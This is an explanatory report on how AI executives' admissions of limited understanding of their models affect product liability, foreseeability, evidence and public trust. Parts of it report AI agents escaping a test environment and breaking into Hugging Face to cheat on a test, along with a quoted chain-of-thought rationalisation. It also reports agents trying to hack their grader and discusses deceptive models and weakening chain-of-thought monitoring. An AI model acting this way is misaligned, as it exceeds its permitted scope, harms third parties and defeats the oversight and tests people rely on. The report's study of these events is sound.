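# How AI Developers' Admissions of Limited Understanding Affect Liability, Warnings and Public Trust

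## Background: opaque models and the law of harmful products

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He added that outsiders who find this alarming are right to be concerned. Leaders of other AI companies have made similar admissions, meaning statements in which a developer concedes a limit on what it knows about its model or can do with it. In September 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* still described the people building the leading systems as admitting that they cannot fully control these systems because they do not fully understand them.

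If one of these products injures someone and she sues, her lawyer might quote Amodei to show that the company sold a product it knew it did not understand. The company's lawyer might quote the same sentence to show that nobody could have foreseen the injury. How much either argument helps depends on the type of claim, because what the maker knew is central to some claims and irrelevant to others.

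### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. A chatbot builds an answer by running this computation, picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition. Its result depends on the model's weights, a list of numbers that has many billions of entries in a large model.

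Nobody types those numbers in. They start out random. A training program then feeds the model a passage of text and checks what probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Engineers call the size of the error the loss, and the usual formula for it is a negative logarithm:

loss = −ln p(next word, given the words so far)

The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave the right word one chance in a hundred. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training also change the weights in small steps, but they use other scores, such as people's ratings of the model's answers or an automatic check of whether code runs.

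The designers do make decisions, and Amodei lists the main ones in a footnote: the basic architecture (how the calculations fit together), the broad type of data, and the training algorithm. He compares the work to growing a plant. The gardener picks the species, water, light and trellis, which settle roughly where the plant will grow, but nobody can predict where each branch will go. With ordinary software, programmers write the features, such as tipping in a food-delivery app, and an engineer can open the code and find the lines for them. A language model has no such lines for summarising a contract well or for getting a date in it wrong.

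### Why the numbers do not explain an output

A developer has complete access to its own model and can print every weight and record every intermediate result that leads to a particular answer. That record is still nearly useless to a person who wants to know why the model recommended one medicine over another, because none of the numbers is labelled with what it represents. Anthropic's researchers found a few "neurons", the small computing units of the network, that each responded to one recognisable concept, but most responded to a mix of unrelated ones. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts, which researchers call superposition.

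Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings, and they have made progress. Amodei reports that his company identified more than 30 million concepts, or "features", inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the company had found about 3 per cent of the total at most. Researchers can sometimes follow a chain of features through to an answer. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin. When Amodei wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of these chains, by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

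*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a November review of the field, described the research as still confined to toy models or small fragments of larger networks. It also noted that researchers have no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful to what the network computed or is an interpretation people have imposed on it. This second gap may be the more serious one for a court, since an expert witness could give a neat account of an output and the other side would have no agreed way to check it. Obtaining the weights would not be enough either. Existing methods, according to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), work from the network's internal states, most of them recorded while it runs. A plaintiff who had the weights would still have to run the model again on the conversation in question and then interpret the results.

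A developer can still study its model from the outside. It can ask the model a hundred thousand questions and count the dangerous answers, much as a tester can learn that an appliance overheats without knowing why.

### The legal terms, with a space heater

If an electric space heater catches fire and burns a family's living room, the family's claim against the maker falls under tort law. These mostly judge-made rules let people recover money from those whose wrongful or injurious acts harmed them. Tort law in the United States is mainly state law, so details vary. California and Florida matter most here because the largest group of chatbot suits is in California's courts and the best-known early ruling applied Florida law.

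Negligence is the tort of carelessness. The family would have to show that the maker owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, for instance by never running the heater overnight before selling it, and that this failure caused the damage. Liability depends partly on what the maker knew and on what a reasonable maker would have found out or anticipated, so ignorance does not automatically excuse it. In Florida, a duty arises when an activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant is in a position to control the risk. Harm is foreseeable here if a reasonable maker would have anticipated its general kind. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this duty rule to a chatbot company.

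Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. In product liability, the branch of tort law that deals with defective products, it focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. Its purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), is to make manufacturers bear the costs of the injuries their products cause. A family can also bring a product claim in negligence, and families often bring both kinds of claim. Lawyers sort product defects into three kinds.

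A manufacturing defect is a fault in an individual unit, such as a loose wire in one heater. Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the product had the defect when it left the defendant's hands, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the defect was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the maker knew about the defect, and the maker is liable even if its inspections are the best in the industry.

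In a design defect, every heater matches the plan, but the plan itself is at fault, for example because it doesn't include a switch to cut the power when the heater tips over. Under one California test, set out in the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the jury considers whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. What the maker could foresee matters under this test only in deciding which uses count. Some other design-defect tests give the maker's foresight more weight.

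A warning defect is a missing or inadequate notice, as when the heater gives off harmful fumes near fresh paint and the box carries no warning. Knowledge matters here, even though the claim is still called strict liability. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) requires that the risk was known, or was knowable in light of the scientific knowledge generally accepted at the time. The test is what scientists knew, so a maker gains nothing by not reading the literature. The wording has been contentious. An older version of the instruction referred to scientific knowledge "available" at the time, and the Judicial Council of California recorded more public comment on a committee's proposal to revise it than on any other proposal in the batch. California also lets plaintiffs bring failure to warn as a negligence claim, which has a separate instruction, *CACI No. 1222. Negligence*.

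These rules apply only to products, and it is unsettled whether software counts as one. According to the Congressional Research Service, many courts have historically limited product liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs, and treated software as a service or a means of conveying ideas. Some courts have recently treated software as a product, at least when it is mass-marketed and the developer controls its design. The Garcia court treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of any check on users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

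Each of these tort claims requires causation. If the heater had a loose wire but the fire began in the wall socket, the maker is not liable. Causation does not depend on the maker's knowledge, though in warning cases it does depend on the user's. Under Florida law, as the Garcia court noted, buyers cannot blame an injury on what the label left out if they never read the label or already knew of the danger.

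Consumer protection law is separate from tort law. Every state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and many of these statutes also cover unfair ones. State attorneys general are the main enforcers, though many states let consumers sue as well. If a manufacturer prints "cannot start a fire" on a heater's box, an attorney general may be able to act on that claim before the heater causes a fire. Many of the state statutes draw on federal law, under which a claim can be deceptive even if the seller did not know it was false. Some state statutes, however, require knowledge or intent for certain claims or for higher penalties.

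| Claim or element | In the heater case | Does the maker's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The maker skipped a test that a careful maker would have run | Yes: what it knew and what it reasonably should have known |
| Manufacturing defect | One heater has a loose wire | No |
| Design defect | No heater of this model has a tip-over switch | Little under the consumer-expectation test; more under some others |
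| Warning defect | The box has no notice about fumes | Yes: the risk must have been known or knowable |
| Causation | The fire began in the heater and not in the socket | No |
| Consumer protection | The box promises that the heater "cannot start a fire" | Usually not for deception; some state statutes differ |

### The stages of a lawsuit

News reports on AI litigation often fail to distinguish between documents of very different weight. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what she says happened and which laws she says the defendant broke. No judge has yet tested these claims. AI developers face many complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen against that company on 13 and 14 October 2026 alone, eight of them from state attorneys general. Those eight share the same lawyers and long identical passages,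 so they are not eight independent assessments. In November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an account of AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's systems and broke into another company's platform.

Both sides may agree on some of what a complaint contains. The October suits, for instance, cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident with its agents. Much of the rest is the plaintiffs' version. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts the plaintiffs' contention in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case over a teenager's suicide, that ChatGPT was a defective product. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes the defence's account that the chatbot directed the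 teenager more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted.

A defendant usually begins by filing a motion to dismiss (in California's state courts, a demurrer), arguing that the plaintiff should lose even if everything she alleges is true. OpenAI has filed such a motion in a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A federal judge deciding such a motion accepts the alleged facts as true, but not the plaintiff's legal conclusions, and considers whether those facts make the claim plausible. If they do, the case continues.

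*Garcia*, the most cited example, got no further than this stage. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to Character.AI's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let nearly all of her claims proceed; Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress was dismissed. The judge wrote that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk, but she was relying on the complaint's unproven allegations that they knew of the dangers. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The case then settled, as one of a group of settlements across four states, according to scenarica's *The Warning Label*, and no appeal court ever reviewed the ruling. The order is one trial judge's view,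 which other courts may follow or ignore.

If the judge denies the motion, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The plaintiff would get the developer's internal test results at this stage. The judge may then decide the case without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. Otherwise a jury, or sometimes the judge, hears the evidence and decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not.

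Most AI injury cases are far from that point. In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve suits over ChatGPT into a single coordinated proceeding, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), but this step is procedural and doesn't decide the merits. The Congressional Research Service found in August 2026 that suits over health-related AI, among which it counts the Character.AI cases, were generally at an early phase and had produced no findings on the merits. On 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all.

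## What AI executives have said, and what each statement concedes

AI executives have conceded different things about their models, though lawyers and journalists often quote them as if they had all made the same admission. A developer may be unable to explain why its model produced a given output (unexplained mechanism), predict what the model will do in new situations (unpredicted behaviour), make the model reliably behave as intended (incomplete control), or show how safe the model is with the tests it has (inadequate measurement). An executive who concedes one of these has not necessarily conceded the rest, and a statement that was accurate in 2023 may not be accurate now.

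### Statements from 2023 to 2025

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made an early and much-quoted admission on CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2023, soon after Google released its chatbot Bard. In CBS News' transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, he says people in the field call part of the technology a "black box" because "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong", though researchers had some ideas and were getting better at it. The interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked why Google had released something to society that it did not fully understand. Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either." He also said nobody had yet solved hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods confidently, which means developers' control over them is limited. Pichai still told Pelley he thought Bard was safe for society,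 given that Google had launched it as a limited experiment.

The programme's narrator also said that a Google system had adapted to Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, said on air only that the system could translate Bengali after a little prompting. AIwire reported on the argument that followed in *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023).

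Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered a similar question on 30 May 2024 at a Geneva summit held by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," he said, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Thompson, who runs *The Atlantic*, asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman answered that nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron either, yet people can follow rules and explain themselves. He added that "the behavior of these systems is extremely well characterized". In the same answer, he conceded that the models' inner workings are unexplained but denied that OpenAI had a problem measuring their behavior. One news headline turned this into *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t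 understand how AI works*.

Amodei went further in March 2025, telling a Washington audience in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". Staff and government institutes can test them beforehand, he said, but "there's no way to be sure". Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that ordinary code will never do a certain thing, but he said they cannot do this for a model. He also called it "very difficult" to control models and make them reliable.

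His essay the following month contains all four admissions. Amodei wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it chooses one word over another. He wrote that they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour they did not intend, and that they "can't fully set the limits" on what models do, which he gave as a reason that banks and other high-stakes users hold back from using them. He also wrote that it is hard "to know for sure how dangerous they are", partly because questioning a deceptive model will not reliably expose its deception.

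### Statements of 2026

Most of the 2026 statements refer to one incident. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on the test.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that month, when discussing the incident, that models are now capable in so many areas that "sometimes it's hard to lose track of any one dimension", presumably meaning that it is hard to keep track. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, took him to mean that companies were struggling to measure everything their models can do. Cirrone (2026), in *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control*, reported the same remarks as a warning that engineers were struggling to control the models. The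 quoted words support Forlini's interpretation, since they concede inadequate measurement. A lawyer who relied on Cirrone's headline would attribute to Brockman an admission about control that those words do not contain.

In August, Brockman wrote on his blog that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. This admission is more specific than most because Brockman identifies the company, the capability and the direction of the error.

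More statements followed in the first week of September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI. He also told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Both remarks are vague, and the first is about AI's effects on the world, so neither clearly concedes anything about a particular model. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's own safety methods, was more precise: "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". Alignment auditing means checking whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

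OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, described modern AI as "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Six days later, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI which helps to build better AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". His warning is conditional and concerns the future, though he also acknowledged incidents at Anthropic that were similar to the Hugging Face break-in but less severe.

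Google DeepMind's statement is less direct. Axios quotes the company's description of its interpretability tools, which researchers use to look for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". The company evidently thinks it cannot take a model's account of itself at face value, but that is an inference, not an admission. None of the best-known statements of 2026 comes from Meta or SpaceX's AI division. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but endorsing a slowdown is not an admission about SpaceX's own models.

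| Date | Speaker and setting | What the statement concedes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Pichai, *60 Minutes* | Unexplained mechanism; incomplete control over false statements |
| May 2024 | Altman, Geneva summit | Unexplained mechanism only |
| March 2025 | Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations | Unpredicted behaviour, incomplete control, inadequate measurement |
| April 2025 | Amodei, essay on interpretability | All four |
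| July and August 2026 | Brockman, press meeting and blog | Inadequate measurement |
| September 2026 | Hubinger, online post | Inadequate measurement, and getting worse |
| September 2026 | Pachocki, essay | Unexplained mechanism, incomplete control, inadequate measurement |
| September 2026 | Amodei, essay on pacing | A risk that understanding and control will fall behind |

### Why one admission does not imply another

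Doctors have used inhaled anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Their effects are nevertheless well measured and fairly predictable. Anaesthetists know, for example, the concentration at which half of patients will not move when a surgeon cuts the skin.

People can also explain how a system behaves without always being able to predict where it will end up. Amodei's essay lists cellular automata among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. The best known is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of live and dead cells. It has only two rules. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Anyone can explain why a given cell is alive by checking its neighbours one step earlier. But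 mathematicians have proved that no method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

People can also control something they cannot fully predict. A lottery operator cannot say which ball will come out, but knows the exact odds and can make sure that no ball has a number above 49. Conversely, forecasters understand the physics of a hurricane, measure its wind and predict its track days ahead, but nobody can change its course.

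Inadequate measurement can exist on its own too, because it depends partly on how much testing the maker has done. Suppose a company makes a simple switch that it understands completely, and tests it *n* times without a failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still consistent with that result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If a developer asks its model 100,000 questions and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day could give 30 dangerous answers daily. Even that estimate assumes the test questions resemble the ones users will ask, and users keep finding new ones. This arithmetic is one way to understand Amodei's remark about a million people.

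The four limits are often connected in practice. Amodei argues that developers cannot predict harmful behaviour because they cannot see the mechanisms that would produce it. That connection is an empirical claim about today's models, so a lawyer who has proved one limit still needs evidence for the next.

Estimates of catastrophe do not belong on the list because they are not admissions of limited understanding. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quoted a researcher who had just left Anthropic as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". Amodei's September essay similarly forecast that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Both statements express a belief about a danger, and someone could hold such a belief because she understood a system very well, as when an engineer predicts that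 a bridge will fall. Pichai, by contrast, admitted ignorance and thought his product was safe.

### How accurate the admissions are in late 2026

Taken literally, the statement that developers do not understand their models is too strong. Researchers can extract concepts from a model, as the earlier account of Anthropic's 30 million features showed, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network. It takes the list of numbers *x* that the model holds at some point in its computation and tries to rebuild it from a much longer list of candidate features *f*, while using as few of them as possible. A common version minimises

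‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in the copy and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them: a high value gives features that people find easier to name but a poorer copy. Whatever the copy leaves out goes unexplained.

Researchers can check whether a feature matters by changing it. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. The company also ran an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively, though Amodei does not say how they would have done without them.

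Even so, Pichai's 2023 sentence holds up well. In most cases a developer still cannot tell from a model's internal workings why it gave a particular wrong answer, though it can often say something about which concepts were active, which was much harder in 2023. Anthropic's features came from a model that was already a year old when Amodei wrote, and he noted that larger models are more complicated. He set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, were still needed "if we want to keep up".

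Developers have a second source of explanations, which Pichai did not have. Many recent models write out their intermediate reasoning as text before they answer or act, and OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring this "chain of thought". It helped investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, when they found that one agent had written, "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The agent had at least written down a reason for that action, along with the limit it was crossing.

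Pachocki concedes, however, that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) summarises his reasons: the reasoning is increasingly mixed with conversation and the use of software tools, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and stronger models can think well without writing anything down. Mills reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, a change OpenAI says it did not intend. The volume of material is also a problem. The outside investigators of the break-in had so much that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they themselves called "often-unreliable".

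Later statements have cast more doubt on some of the reassurances than on the admissions. In 2024 Altman said that model behaviour was "extremely well characterized". He was referring to older, weaker models, but two years later OpenAI's president conceded that the company had misjudged what its models could do. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that no unexpected behaviour had "yet risen to major levels of concern". By September 2026 he was describing agents that attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

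### The dispute over sincerity

Some readers take these statements at face value. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, reviewed Pachocki's essay in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and headed the opening "An Excellent Warning". He reads the essay as committing OpenAI to hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, though it would need international coordination to do the rest. Amodei likewise presents his own company's warnings as sincere, writing that Anthropic tells the public about risks "even when this gets us accused of hype". He had also criticised people who discuss AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and asked for sober analysis, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026).

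Others hear a sales pitch, since a product that its own makers can barely control must be powerful. When Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, his host raised the cynic's view that Anthropic's talk of its mission "is all marketing". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more careful argument. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He objects less to Amodei's honesty than to letting someone in this position decide how the industry is policed.

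Some observers wondered whether OpenAI had staged the Hugging Face incident to show off its models' hacking skills. Forlini found no evidence of that and noted reports that OpenAI's safety staff were alarmed. But she also noted that the company's post about the incident ended by inviting security teams to apply for access to the models. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) pointed out that on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI also published a post saying that its agents do 3.1 days of work for every human day. But according to Fortune (2026), that post also disclosed that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

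The theory that these admissions are promotional fits some better than others. Saying "we underestimated" a model's hacking ability makes the model look capable, but a company probably doesn't sell more subscriptions by saying it cannot tell why its chatbot invented a book title. Amodei's interpretability essay still has a commercial side, since he wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" in industries that need explanations.

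A third group thinks the admissions are a way of escaping blame. The commentary that Huxiu republished from a Chinese social media account makes this case against Pachocki's phrase about AI being grown. It argues that people choose the data, the loss function and the training method, and decide when to start training, and that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights, is not a seed sprouting by itself. It also accuses Pachocki of treating what is not yet known as unknowable. The commentary has a clear political aim, which is to persuade China to ignore American calls for a slowdown, but its point about human choices does not depend on that aim, and Amodei accepts the point. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

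The comparison with the human mind is easier to criticize as evasive. Pichai and Altman both used it when interviewers asked why they were releasing something they did not understand, and Amodei used a version of it to explain why he could give no guarantees. It is a fair reply to the idea that nobody should ever rely on an unexplained system, but a weak answer about responsibility, because nobody designed and sold the human mind, and an employer may be liable for an employee's careless acts without understanding how the employee's brain works.

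Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, accuses AI companies of hypocrisy. In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that the letter asked governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, JB Branch, the group's director of federal AI governance, replied that the same companies were spending millions on lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards. He argued that if the threat is serious enough to require urgent government action, it also justifies binding rules on the companies that created it.

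Amodei does not address Branch, but his later essays serve as a reply. In September he called on governments to require other leading companies to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic was committing to do, and in November he proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments and audits. He also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The essays answer Branch's charge for Anthropic at most, and only if the laws Anthropic supports in private are as strict as the ones it describes in public. Even a company that hypocritically lobbies against safety rules could still be right that its models are dangerous.

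### Evidence that would help to settle it

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of whether its warnings are sincere than how worried its executives sound. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after the break-in to strengthen security, according to Axios, and Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Both companies gave up time, which fits a sincere warning. But at the end of July, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, weeks before Brockman conceded that the company had underestimated one of those risks. OpenAI moved the work to other teams, and The Next Web noted that it had not said who now signs off on the assessments.

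The timing of the admissions is harder to interpret. Several came within days of Astra's release, as one would expect if they were promotion. But reporters also ask more questions at a launch, and the outside investigation of the break-in had come out only a week earlier. An executive who used ignorance mainly as an excuse would probably mention it when asked about harm and leave it out of the advertising.

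The most useful comparison would be between what executives say on stage and what their companies write when they have other reasons to be careful. Plaintiffs can demand internal test reports in discovery, and these would show whether engineers had raised the same doubts before anything went wrong. Anthropic's prospectus gives another account of the same facts.

Detailed disclosure also helps. After the break-in, executives at other AI firms demanded to know how it had happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman dodged journalists' questions while OpenAI promised a public technical report. But a company can publish a lot and still omit what matters. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted Amodei's concession about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside evaluators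 with the same access as employees could check those choices, if they are free to publish their findings. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some such evaluators.

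## Foreseeability: whether a maker can foresee harm it says it cannot predict

A jury can hear what Amodei or Altman said on stage only if the rule against hearsay allows it. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a lawyer offers to prove its content is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker.

### How a public statement reaches the jury

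A party cannot use that rule to keep out its own words. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against the party that made it. For a company, this includes statements by anyone it authorised to speak on the subject, and statements employees made, while still employed, about matters within the scope of their jobs.

California's state courts reach the same result for a chief executive through exceptions to the hearsay rule. Section 1220 of the Evidence Code covers a party's own statements, and section 1222 covers statements by a person the party authorised to speak for it. California has no equivalent of the federal provision on statements by ordinary employees, so its judges look at how senior the speaker was and whether speaking on the subject was part of the job. Hubinger's post about alignment auditing would probably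 be admissible against Anthropic in federal court, since auditing is his job. A California judge might first want evidence that Anthropic had authorised him to speak for it.

The rule admits a statement only against the speaker's side. OpenAI cannot use it to put Altman's old interviews before a jury in its own defence; Altman would normally have to testify and face cross-examination. Nor can a plaintiff suing OpenAI use it to bring in Amodei's essay, because Anthropic is not a party to her case. She can still offer the essay just to show that warnings about unpredictable models were circulating by April 2025. The hearsay rule does not apply to that use, because it doesn't depend on whether the essay is accurate.

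The words must also be the speaker's own. A newspaper's account of a speech adds a second layer of hearsay, so a careful lawyer would get the recording or the original essay. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 106, the other side can have the surrounding passage introduced when fairness requires it. A jury that heard Altman say OpenAI had not solved interpretability would probably also hear him say that the models' behaviour was well characterised.

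Once a remark is in evidence, the company can still contest it by calling the executive to explain that he was speaking loosely, or an engineer to contradict him. A judicial admission, by contrast, is a formal concession within the lawsuit, such as when the company's answer to the complaint agrees with an allegation. It settles the point unless the judge lets the company withdraw it. A plaintiff can try to turn an executive's television remark into a judicial admission. During discovery, she can send the company a written request to admit that, on the day it released the model, it could not predict how the model would respond to suicidal users. The company must then admit this, deny it or explain why it can do neither.

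### What a statement can prove

Executives' statements are most useful for proving what a company knew. They can show that the company had notice (information that would have led a careful maker to investigate) and sometimes that it actually knew of a risk. The date of the statement matters. Amodei said in March 2025 that nobody knows what a model can do until a million people use it, which could help someone injured by an Anthropic model in 2026. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking ability. His post is evidence that the company's earlier tests were poor, but it also suggests that OpenAI did not know the full danger in July.

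Knowledge matters even more for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must connect this state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent, and a chief executive's words may help to do so. Florida's statute also requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and it defines gross negligence as a conscious disregard of or indifference to others' safety.

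*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows how specific the knowledge usually has to be. A California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and its managers went ahead although they knew of inexpensive remedies. Amodei's statement that developers do not understand their creations identifies no particular injury or remedy that Anthropic rejected. An internal message reporting that a model had encouraged test users to harm themselves would be much closer to the Ford evidence. A company could also argue that executives who warn the public and ask for regulation are not indifferent to safety, though a jury might ask why they kept selling the product.

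A general admission of limited understanding cannot prove that a particular output caused a particular injury. The plaintiff must still show that the failing she alleges produced the output, and that the output contributed to the harm. If the developer cannot explain why its model gave an answer, she will probably struggle to explain it too. So the admission that helps her prove what the company knew may also reveal a gap in her own case.

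### Two arguments from unpredictability

A developer could defend itself against a negligence claim like this:

1. A maker is liable in negligence only for harm that a reasonable maker would have foreseen.
2. Nobody, including the maker, can predict what the model will do in a new situation.
3. If nobody can predict the behaviour, nobody can foresee the harm that results from it.
4. The maker is therefore not liable in negligence for that harm.

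The first premise is a fair summary of the law, and the second comes from the executives. The third is wrong as a general claim, because the legal test concerns only the general kind of harm. A bus company, for example, can foresee that some of its drivers will crash even though it cannot predict which ones or where.

In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), an electric company had marked an area as safe for digging, and a worker was injured there when his trenching machine struck an underground cable. The Florida Supreme Court held that it did not matter whether the company could have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen. The court also distinguished two uses of foreseeability. A judge deciding whether the company owed a duty asks whether its activity created a broad zone of risk, while a jury deciding whether its carelessness legally caused the injury looks more closely at what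 actually happened. A judge could therefore rule that an AI developer owed a duty, and a jury could still find that the developer's carelessness did not legally cause the injury.

A plaintiff can build the opposite argument from the same admission:

1. The maker knew that its model would sometimes act in ways nobody intended.
2. The maker gave the model access to people or computer systems that such actions could harm.
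3. A reasonable maker would have foreseen the kinds of harm that this access made possible.
4. The harm was therefore foreseeable, even though the particular action was not.

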